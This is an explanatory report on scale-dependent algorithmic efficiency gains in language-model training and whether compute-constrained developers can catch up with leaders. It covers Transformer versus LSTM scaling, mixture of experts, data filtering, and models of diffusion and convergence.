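# Scale-dependent algorithmic gains and catch-up by compute-constrained developers

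## What does it mean for an efficiency gain to depend on scale?

Developers can make a better AI model by using more computation to train it or by improving the training method so that the same computation achieves more. Researchers call an improvement in method an efficiency gain and measure it by the computation it saves. Some efficiency gains save the same proportion of computation in every training run, while others save a larger proportion as the run gets larger.

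The distinction matters most to developers with few chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues that a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' chips probably cannot make up the difference with better algorithms, partly because some innovations favor whoever trains at the largest scale. The essay presents this as an opinion based on limited evidence. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that language-model training became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, at 2023 levels of compute, and attributes most of that gain to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. If this is right, much of a decade's algorithmic progress was available only to developers who could afford large training runs. However, the paper extrapolates from models with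 at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb gives it for most language models:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens therefore needs 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is close to the 1.3 × 10²² that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical training compute for a notable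 model in 2023, although the largest models that year used far more.

A developer with a tenth as many chips can use the same amount of training compute by running them ten times as long. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 processors, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, perform about 10²⁴ operations in thirty days, and a hundred can do the same work in three hundred days. A small laboratory can also give a larger share of its chips to one run, whereas large developers divide theirs among many uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. But a laboratory that commits its chips to one long run has little compute left for experiments or customers, and its model may be out of date by the time it is finished.

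Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of text. Pretraining loss is the model's average error at that task, and lower is better. A loss of 2.13, for instance, means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 12%.

When researchers train a series of larger and larger models by one method, the loss falls in a regular way, which they describe with a scaling law:

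L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and which no model can remove. The rest, the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows, and the scaling exponent α determines how fast. Plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α and a height set by A.

DeepMind researchers fitted the best-known scaling law in 2022 and named it after their model Chinchilla. In the form that Gundlach and colleagues reproduce, E is 1.69 and α is about 0.154 when the developer divides compute well between parameters and data. Under this law, the 10-billion-parameter model above would reach a loss of about 2.13, of which 0.44 is reducible. Ten times more compute would cut the reducible part by about 30%, so a developer with a tenth of its rival's training compute and the same method would end up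 with a reducible loss about 1.4 times as high.

These constants depend on the text and how it is split into tokens. Using their own data, Gundlach and colleagues fit an exponent of 0.093 and an irreducible loss of 1.9 to a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The difference from 0.154 does not show that one method is better than the other, because a fair comparison requires the same text and tokens.

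### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is how many times less compute a new method needs to match the result of an old one. Earlier studies mostly treated it as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, f(C). A model trained with the new method using compute C/f(C) performs as well as one trained with the old method using compute C. Because C is the old method's compute, if f is 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method reaches the same performance with 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

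The function follows directly from the two scaling laws. Let the old method have constants A₁ and α₁, the new one A₂ and α₂, and let both face the same irreducible loss. Setting the two reducible losses equal gives A₁ × C^(−α₁) = A₂ × (C/f)^(−α₂), and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

When the exponents are equal, f is constant and the two methods' lines are parallel on the logarithmic plot. When the new method has the larger exponent, its line is steeper and f grows with compute. For example, with made-up exponents of 0.06 for the old method and 0.08 for the new, f grows as the fourth root of C, so a 10,000-fold increase in compute raises f tenfold.

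The table shows three invented cases.

| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | Constant gain | Growing gain | Gain that starts as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| 10²⁴ | 3 | 200 | 10 |

The constant gain is scale-invariant, so it cuts the compute required to a third for a student and for the largest company alike. The other two gains are scale-dependent. The growing gain is slightly smaller than the constant one at 10¹⁶ FLOP but nearly seventy times as large at 10²⁴. In the last column, the new method needs ten times as much compute as the old one at the smallest scale, breaks even at 10²⁰ and saves nine tenths of the compute at 10²⁴. The two scale-dependent gains grow at the same rate and differ only in where the new method's line crosses the old one's.

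Anyone who tested the method in the last column only at 10¹⁶ FLOP would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such algorithms exist but don't name a confirmed case. There is better evidence for gains that grow with scale, because the same researchers measured one when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. A developer who somehow knows that a gain is scale-invariant can measure it with one test at any scale, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. To measure a scale-dependent gain, the developer has to test at many scales and fit a curve.

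Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering, the removal of poor text before training, which claims that filtering helps at small budgets but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing. Such a gain would favor small developers. Some gains depend on scale for reasons other than a steeper line. If developers follow a mistaken rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, the mistake can hurt them more as their runs grow, and correcting it then helps those with the largest budgets most.

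The measure has two limits. First, the old method may stop improving at some level of performance. Beyond that level f is undefined, because no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one. Second, the result can depend on which measure of performance is used. A method could be scale-invariant for pretraining loss and scale-dependent for solving mathematics problems, or the reverse. Pretraining loss is convenient because it falls smoothly, but users care about what a model can do, and developers now improve that a great deal in later stages of training. A CEG can in principle use any measure of performance, but Forethought knows of no work that gives a clean function from compute to gain for the training that teaches models to reason through problems.

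### Three meanings of catch-up

When people say that a small developer has "caught up", they may mean that it has matched the best model of a year ago, matched today's best model, or overtaken every other developer. Scale dependence affects each of these outcomes differently.

The easiest goal is to match last year's best model, because that target is fixed. Suppose the leader trained it with 10²⁴ FLOP and the small developer has only 10²³. The small developer then needs methods newer than that model, whoever invented them, with a combined CEG of at least 10 when measured at 10²⁴ FLOP. If new methods cut the compute needed for that model threefold every year (a hypothetical rate), the small developer can match it a little over two years after the leader trained it, without buying more chips.

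A growing gain doesn't hinder catch-up here and can even help, since f is evaluated at the target's large scale. But it can make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Suppose a leader adopts the growing-gain method from the table and then raises its compute a thousandfold, from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, without improving the method further. The old method would have needed 10²⁰ FLOP to match the first model and 10²⁴ to match the second, so the leader's advantage over it grows from 20-fold to 200-fold. An observer who compares the leader with the old method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms. But a rival that already uses the leader's method still needs as much compute as before to match any given one of the leader's models, and only a new method would reduce that amount.

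Matching today's best model is harder, because the leader has most of the new methods too. Epoch AI points out that a method available to both developers leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged. To catch up, the small developer needs something that helps only it, or at least helps it much more than the leader. The most promising candidate is training on the outputs of the leader's own model, which Epoch AI guesses narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. A shared method whose gains grow with scale puts the small developer further behind. With the exponents used above, a tenfold shortage of compute leaves its reducible loss 15% higher than the leader's when both use the old method and 20% higher when both use the new one, even though the new method improves both models.

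To overtake, a small developer must find a method that the leader lacks, with a CEG above 10 at the leader's scale. Copying the leader's methods or training on its outputs can at best bring the small developer close enough to try. Scarcity arguably encourages such discoveries, because a laboratory short of chips has to be efficient and may gamble on a risky design that a leader would not try in a run many times more expensive. A scale-dependent method might well supply the factor of 10, but the small developer would have trouble noticing it, because its experiments happen at scales where the gain may be slight or negative. The compute spent on finding an innovation (discovery compute) is separate from the compute needed to use it (execution compute). If the small developer does find such a method and it leaks, the leader can apply it with ten times the compute and gain more from it.

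### Who is short of compute

A compute-constrained developer has several times less compute than the leaders, because of export controls or a lack of money. University groups are the extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a much faster chip. No plausible algorithm makes up for that difference, and academics mostly contribute to the competition by supplying ideas that others test at scale.

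Smaller companies are closer to the leaders in compute, but not very close. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Both are Chinese, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in written testimony that Chinese laboratories are short of compute because of the export controls, the weaker performance and limited supply of Chinese chips, and much less access to capital.

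*China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group put China's AI build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level in September 2026, a gap of five to seven times. This figure compares national construction, so it is weak evidence of how much compute any one laboratory can put into a single model. A tenfold gap is a reasonable round number for a Chinese startup compared with an American leader, but it is probably slightly too large for China's largest technology companies.

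## Which pretraining innovations gain more at larger scale?

The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM (long short-term memory) grows with scale, and it is the best-measured gain of this kind. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models probably grows too, though researchers disagree about how much. Most of the smaller refinements to the Transformer appear to save a roughly constant proportion of compute across scales, while data filtering appears to help less at larger scale.

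### The Transformer and the LSTM

An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer keeps the whole passage available and uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. To compare how they scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They trained both on C4, a collection of web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. The largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For each design, they first searched for the best learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters.

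They also trained an early version of the Transformer, which they recreated by reversing four refinements that developers adopted after 2017. These refinements changed the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer), the normalization that keeps the network's numbers in a steady range, the encoding of word order, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate. For each design, they fitted a scaling law to the lowest loss at each level of compute.

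The slopes of reducible loss against compute, on log-log axes, were −0.093 for the modern Transformer, −0.089 for the early one and −0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes larger models. With these slopes, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

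The modern Transformer's advantage over the early one grows by a factor of only about 1.1 for every tenfold increase in compute, so their lines are nearly parallel, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the advantage as scale-invariant. They also treat the difference between AdamW, the usual method for adjusting parameters, and the older method SGD as scale-invariant, although their training runs with SGD were less stable.

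The later refinements also achieve less together than their separate effects suggest. In tests on a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44 and the newer activation function a factor of 1.17, while the choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered. Multiplying the separate effects of all four refinements gives 3.55x, but reversing all four at once made a difference of only 1.33x. The researchers suggest that the parts of a modern Transformer suit one another, so replacing just one with an older part does more harm than that older part did in its original setting.

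The experiments don't show why the LSTM's line is shallower, but the LSTM's fixed memory is a likely reason. A larger model can use subtler and more distant clues in a text, but an LSTM has to fit them all into its memory, where newer material displaces older. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, point instead to parallel processing. During training, a Transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once, while a recurrent network such as the LSTM has to process them in order. Parallel processing makes large training runs much faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it can't explain a steeper line on a plot of loss against FLOP.

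Earlier research is divided on whether a model's design can change the slope. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that it made little difference, and much of the theory attributes the slope to the data. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found steeper slopes for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. They also found that LSTMs were more efficient at small scales, which would make the Transformer an actual case of an innovation that hurts at small scale and helps at large scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the Transformer and LSTM lines would cross near 10¹³ FLOP, far below the range they fitted.

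### How far the lines can be extended

The 3,360x estimate applies at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude more than the largest of these runs. Extending the lines that far, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer, as developers first scaled it, needed 352 times less compute than an LSTM. The 2022 switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide compute between parameters and data, contributes a calculated factor of 3.7. The scale-invariant changes contribute about 2.6x, bringing the total to 3,360x. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on that measure. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might amount to only 20x.

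The fits reproduce the published multipliers only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the Transformer's compute. An LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match that Transformer, so the LSTM fit has to be extrapolated about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run.

Extrapolating this far turns a small error in slope into a large error in the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. The total then ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they held the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The wider range is less informative because holding A fixed also changes the predicted losses at scales where they had measurements. In every variant, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. The estimate has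 also changed since the first version of the paper, which put the total at 6,930x, a figure that still appears in the conference abstract.

Results from 2017 offer a partial check. The smaller of the two original Transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and matched a translation system that had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. From this and a similar comparison, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20x to 50x. Gundlach and colleagues' lines give about 77x at 2017 levels of compute. The estimates agree reasonably well, given that the 2017 results come from a different task and different rival systems, but this check covers only the first two of the five orders of magnitude.

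Better tuning might make the LSTM's line steeper. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They used a single recurrent layer because LSTMs with two layers did worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes. But this choice leaves the larger LSTMs with relatively few parameters for processing the sequence. In the largest, 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters represent the vocabulary (384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens), which leaves about 1.2 million for everything else. A large LSTM with several layers might follow a different line.

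The LSTMs also trained on at most 32 tokens of context at a time and the Transformers on 128, which favors the Transformers. But 128 tokens is only about a paragraph, and attention should help more with longer texts. The Transformer's advantage probably grows with compute, but 352x is a rough guess at its size by 2023.

### Tests at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues sorted seven innovations into "compute-dependent" and "compute-independent" ones. They define a compute-dependent innovation as one that helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a great deal at high compute. They estimated each innovation's gain from published results, then tested five of the seven themselves.

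For the tests, the researchers used nanoGPT, a compact program for training small language models, to train models with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model took divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the same loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, the researchers used its lowest loss as the target for both.

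| Innovation | Their class | Gain from published results | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50x | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11x | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7x | 0.515x | 0.964x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | About 1x | 0.673x | 0.931x |
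| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.7x | 1.870x | 1.350x |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67x | 1.836x | 1.421x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1x | 1.063x | 1.000x |

With sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention shares part of the attention calculation to save memory, mainly when people use the finished model. Both made training less efficient at the smaller size and nearly broke even at the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as the pattern of a compute-dependent innovation. However, neither efficiency gain exceeded 1, the break-even point, so the tests don't establish whether either technique would improve training efficiency at larger sizes.

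Two model sizes provide little evidence of a trend, because a line passes through any two points, and the larger models here used only about 2.2 times as much compute as the smaller ones. If sparse attention kept improving at the rate between those two sizes, it would reduce compute by a factor of more than 200 after another thousandfold increase in scale. No other evidence suggests savings that large.

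The results for the larger models also contain an inconsistency. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both lower than the unmodified model's 3.542. By the researchers' definition, a method that gets below the target loss within the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1, yet they report gains below 1 for both. If the losses are correct, both methods already helped at 110 million parameters.

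The gain from the supposedly compute-independent innovations also depended on model size. Rotary embeddings (the newer encoding of word order), layer normalization and FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on a chip) together gave 3.48x at the smaller size and only 1.80x at the larger one. The fixed number of steps may explain the drop, since it stopped the larger model at an earlier stage of its training. Better evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared bundles of similar refinements at about a dozen sizes and found nearly parallel scaling lines, meaning that the gain barely changed with size.

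The classification mixes several meanings of scale. Sanderson and colleagues call multi-query attention compute-dependent partly because its memory savings matter more when large models are in use, even though they put its training gain at about 1x. They class mixture of experts the same way partly because such models need a lot of memory and fast connections between chips. Both reasons might make an innovation suit a rich developer, but neither implies that the training compute it saves grows with scale.

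### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many small networks called experts replace one part of each Transformer layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore hold many more parameters than it uses for any single token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

Gundlach and colleagues count MoE as a constant gain of 2x. They did not test this themselves because small MoE models are hard to train well. Instead, they took the figure from earlier studies, several of which found a gain of 2x or less. Forethought objects that newer work shows a larger gain that grows with compute. If so, the paper understates how much progress depends on scale. Two studies support this objection but disagree about the size of the gain.

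For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. Their main experiments ran from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They varied the share of experts active for each token from 0.8% to 100% and worked out suitable training settings separately for MoE and dense models. At every level of sparsity, the saving over a dense model grew with compute. With about 3% of experts active, their fitted formula gives a gain of about 3x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 4.5x at 10²⁰ and just over 7x at 10²².

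They checked the last figure with one pair of models, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters. The MoE model had 17.5 billion but used only 0.85 billion per token, so its training took about a seventh of the compute. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the MoE model did slightly better on average across a large set of benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0). It did much worse on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). The pair supports a sevenfold compute saving at about 10²² FLOP, as measured by pretraining loss, but one pair cannot confirm that the saving grows with scale.

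Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, found much larger gains. They trained over 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters, and in some they split the experts into smaller pieces so that the router could match tokens to experts more precisely. According to their fits, the best MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP performs as well as a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the dense model needs more than 40 times as much.

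The 40x figure is another extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude. The formula behind it also has an irreducible loss of only 0.47, compared with 1.69 in the Chinchilla law and 1.9 for Gundlach and colleagues. Different text and tokens could explain part of the difference, but an irreducible loss this low is a reason to distrust the formula far outside the range of the data.

At 10²⁰ FLOP, the two studies' estimates differ by a factor of about four. Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to the earlier study's sparser models and partly to its use of the same training settings at every scale. Poorly chosen settings can make the dense models perform worse, which exaggerates how much compute MoE saves. Tian and colleagues tuned their settings more carefully, so their estimate of 7x at 10²² FLOP is more believable.

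Clark and colleagues (2022) had concluded the opposite, that MoE loses its advantage as models grow. Their results implied that dense models would perform better above about a trillion parameters. Both later teams attribute this to Clark and colleagues training every model on the same number of tokens, 130 billion. MoE models need more text than dense ones to do well, so enlarging the model without adding text puts them at a disadvantage. When the later teams increased text and model size together, MoE's advantage grew.

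Even so, it grows slowly. The table compares the rates that follow from the published fits.

| Change in design | Largest runs behind the fit (FLOP) | Growth of the gain for every tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer | About 10¹⁷ | 2.4x |
| Dense to MoE, Ant Group models | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.3x |
| Dense to MoE, fine-grained experts | About 10²⁰ | 1.15x |
| Early to modern Transformer | About 10¹⁷ | 1.1x |

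The gain from fine-grained experts grows only slightly faster with scale than the difference between the two Transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues call scale-invariant, so the dispute over MoE is as much about the size of the gain as about how fast it grows with scale. Dates also explain some of the dispute, since Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and the sparse, fine-grained designs in the newer studies came into wide use later. Replacing their 2x gain for MoE with 7x would raise their total from 3,360x to about 11,800x. This assumes that the MoE gain multiplies with the others, but their tests suggest that gains usually combine to less than their product.

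### Filtering the training text

Better training data is the largest omission from the 3,360x. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it because loss depends on the text, which makes models trained on different datasets hard to compare. They cite a large study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the creators of a newer dataset claimed a 10x gain. If better data had contributed 10x at every scale by 2023, the total would rise to 33,600x, and the share from the two scale-dependent changes would fall from 88% to about 69%, still most of the progress.

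The benefit of strict data filtering may shrink as compute grows. Filtering leaves better text but less of it, so a developer with enough compute has to train on the same text repeatedly, and the model learns less from each repetition. Lower-quality text that the model hasn't seen may then improve it more than good text it has seen many times.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows this effect in models trained on images and their captions. The researchers used an automatic score to select the top 10–20%, 30% or 40% of a pool of 128 million examples. In training runs of 32 million examples, the strictest filter gave the best results and the loosest gave the worst. In runs twenty times as long, the order reversed. By the end of the longer runs, a model trained on the top 10% had seen each example about 50 times, compared with about 12 times for the top 40%.

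Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, went further and removed the filter. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the sample. Models with 15 million parameters did better on four of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, with no sign that more training would change this. When trained for long enough, models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text.

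Large models even benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had put in random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with these pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the intact pages eight to one. In that case, the model was still improving when the experiment ended. The researchers suggest that scrambled pages still teach a model which words tend to occur together. They note that false material that looks reliable could do real harm, but they did not find much of it in Common Crawl.

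The experiment uses a small sample to imitate a future in which compute has outgrown the supply of text. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text could overtake RefinedWeb, a common filtered version, at about 10³⁰ FLOP. This is another very long extrapolation, based on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. That much compute is also at least a thousand times the 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP at which Forethought places the frontier. Filtering should therefore still help both large and small developers, but a leader running short of good text has reason to loosen its filters first.

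## Do scale-dependent gains widen the gap between large and small developers?

A method whose gain grows with compute helps a large developer more than a small one when both adopt it. The gap between them widens on some measures and narrows on others, but the small developer still needs the same multiple of its own compute to match the large one. How much the gap matters in the long run depends on how pretraining loss translates into useful capability, and researchers disagree about that.

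### Two developers switch to Transformers

The change from LSTMs to Transformers makes a convenient example because Gundlach and colleagues published a fitted line for each design. With training compute C in FLOP, the reducible losses are:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal gives the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain, which is about 7x when the LSTM uses 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 340x when the LSTM uses 10²² FLOP. The gain therefore grows by a factor of 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. This is the same trend as the 2.4x growth for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The factors differ because when the LSTM's compute grows tenfold, the Transformer's compute only has to grow by a factor of about 5.3 to match its loss.

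Suppose a small developer has 10²¹ FLOP for a training run and a leader has 10²². The table compares them when both train LSTMs and when both train Transformers.

| Measure of the gap | Both use LSTMs | Both use Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Actual training compute | 10x | 10x |
| Compute an LSTM would need to match each model | 10x | 24x |
| Compute a Transformer would need to match each model | 5.3x | 10x |
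| Ratio of reducible losses | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Difference in loss | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Difference in average probability given to the correct token | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |

An LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the small developer's Transformer and about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the leader's, and the 24x figure is the ratio of the two. All these numbers are rough because they rest on an extrapolation far beyond the largest LSTM run.

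Whether the switch to Transformers increases or reduces the loss difference depends on how much compute the two developers have. With 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to the range of the experiments, the switch increases the difference from 0.48 to 0.54. The Transformer makes the two reducible losses differ by a larger proportion, but it also makes both smaller. Once the small developer has more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, the second effect is stronger and the switch reduces the difference.

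Whether the gap widens therefore depends on the measure. For a small developer that wants to know how many more chips it needs, the relevant measure is actual compute, and it needs ten times as many both before and after the switch. The ratio of reducible losses is more useful for judging how much better the leader's model is, if capability depends on proportional reductions in error.

### Progress depends on the baseline

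The same two Transformers are 24x apart in LSTM compute and 10x apart in Transformer compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that measured rates of algorithmic progress depend on the choice of reference in the same way. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, entirely because the training runs get larger. The gain over dense Transformers stays at 2x, which is the constant they assume for mixture of experts.

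A developer that cannot enlarge its training runs would be wrong to expect gains of 63% a year. Yet forecasts often apply a single multiplier for algorithmic progress to every developer's compute. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the economy, does this and lists it as a limitation, because the real improvement may vary with scale.

The choice also matters when researchers measure capability directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. Algorithmic progress that raises the whole line gives both developers the same number of points and leaves the gap unchanged, while progress that makes the line steeper gives the leader more points. The paper's main estimate assumes that progress only raises the line, and the paper leaves measuring any steepening to future work. If capability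 followed the logarithm of reducible loss, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers would steepen the line by 39% and widen the gap in points by the same proportion.

### Methods that give small runs nothing

Both developers in the example gain a lot from the Transformer. A method that provides no benefit below some scale is more worrying for a small developer.

The gain from replacing the Kaplan scaling rule with Chinchilla scaling grows with compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it is almost exactly 1x at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8x at 10²¹ and 3.4x at 10²². A university group with 10¹⁹ FLOP would gain nothing from the switch, because it would have lost nothing by following the Kaplan rule. These gains are calculations, and it is unclear how many developers followed that rule.

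*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a simple, extreme version of this idea. Better algorithms increase capability proportionally, but only while the developer has enough training compute to use them. Suppose two developers have 10 and 100 units of compute, and capability equals compute multiplied by algorithm quality, with quality counting only up to the amount of compute. When quality is 10, their capabilities are 100 and 1,000. When quality reaches 100, the small developer's capability is still 100, while the large developer's is 10,000. The capability gap has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold, and further algorithmic gains of this kind won't help the small developer unless it gets more compute.

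There is no evidence that real methods stop helping so abruptly. The same paper also suggests that the historical record might be misleading. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing and they wanted to improve large runs. If developers faced a lasting limit on compute, they might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible but hard to test with past data, because compute at the frontier kept growing throughout the period Gundlach and colleagues studied.

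### Cheaper models and better models

So far the comparison has been between two developers at one moment. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, consider what happens as training gets more efficient over time. Their measure of efficiency includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, since both increase the performance a developer gets for its money.

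Efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. For instance, training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the leader as well as everyone else. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which used them to describe what happens when models need less data.

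Both effects appear in the two-developer example. A Transformer needs only about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach the loss that the leader's LSTM reached with 10²² FLOP, which is well within the small developer's compute budget. This is the access effect, and a scale-dependent gain makes it stronger for better models. Matching the leader's old model takes about 340x less compute, while matching the small developer's old model takes 180x less. The performance effect cuts the small developer's reducible loss by 38% and the leader's by 42%. The small developer's new model is therefore much better than the leader's old one, but the proportional gap between the two developers' reducible losses has grown.

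Pilz and colleagues use three developers, with large, medium and small budgets, to illustrate how capabilities spread in the long run while the leaders stay ahead. As efficiency improves, each developer in turn becomes able to train a model with some new capability. By the time the smallest can do so, the largest has moved on to a better model.

The scenario assumes that each developer's spending stays constant and that all developers get each improvement at the same time. Pilz and colleagues expect both assumptions to understate the leaders' advantage. Companies' investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the growth among the largest spenders. Leading laboratories have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The scenario's third assumption,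 by contrast, overstates the leaders' advantage because it ignores the models that small developers can download or use without training them.

### Why the losses might converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), who also worked on the study of LSTMs and Transformers, argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the leaders' advantage will eventually fade because compute has diminishing returns. Each further tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less, so a leader who spends more and more eventually gets little for it.

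They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every model, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and then multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Computation gets 1.4 times cheaper every year and algorithms get 2.8 times more efficient, for both developers. The meek developer's effective compute thus grows by a factor of 3.9 a year and the leader's by a factor of 14. After t years, their losses differ by

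ΔL = 1070 × C₀^(−0.155) × [3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

where C₀ is the compute that both start with, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The difference is zero at the start and peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is down to about 0.09, even though the leader now spends roughly 340,000 times as much. Both reducible losses are approaching zero, so the difference between them has to approach zero too.

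In the model, the ratio of the meek developer's reducible loss to the leader's keeps growing and reaches about seven after ten years. The two developers converge only when the gap is measured as the absolute difference in loss.

It also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast for the meek developer and the leader, which is doubtful if most gains grow with scale. Using the first version of the progress study, Forethought estimated that efficiency at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP doubles about every 13 months, or grows about 1.9x a year. If the meek developer's algorithms improve at that rate and the leader's at 2.8x, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.30 and is still 0.17 after ten years. This is a rough test, because the meek developer's compute is larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP and rises as chips get cheaper. It suggests that scale dependence could roughly double the gap over a decade, but that the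 losses would still eventually converge.

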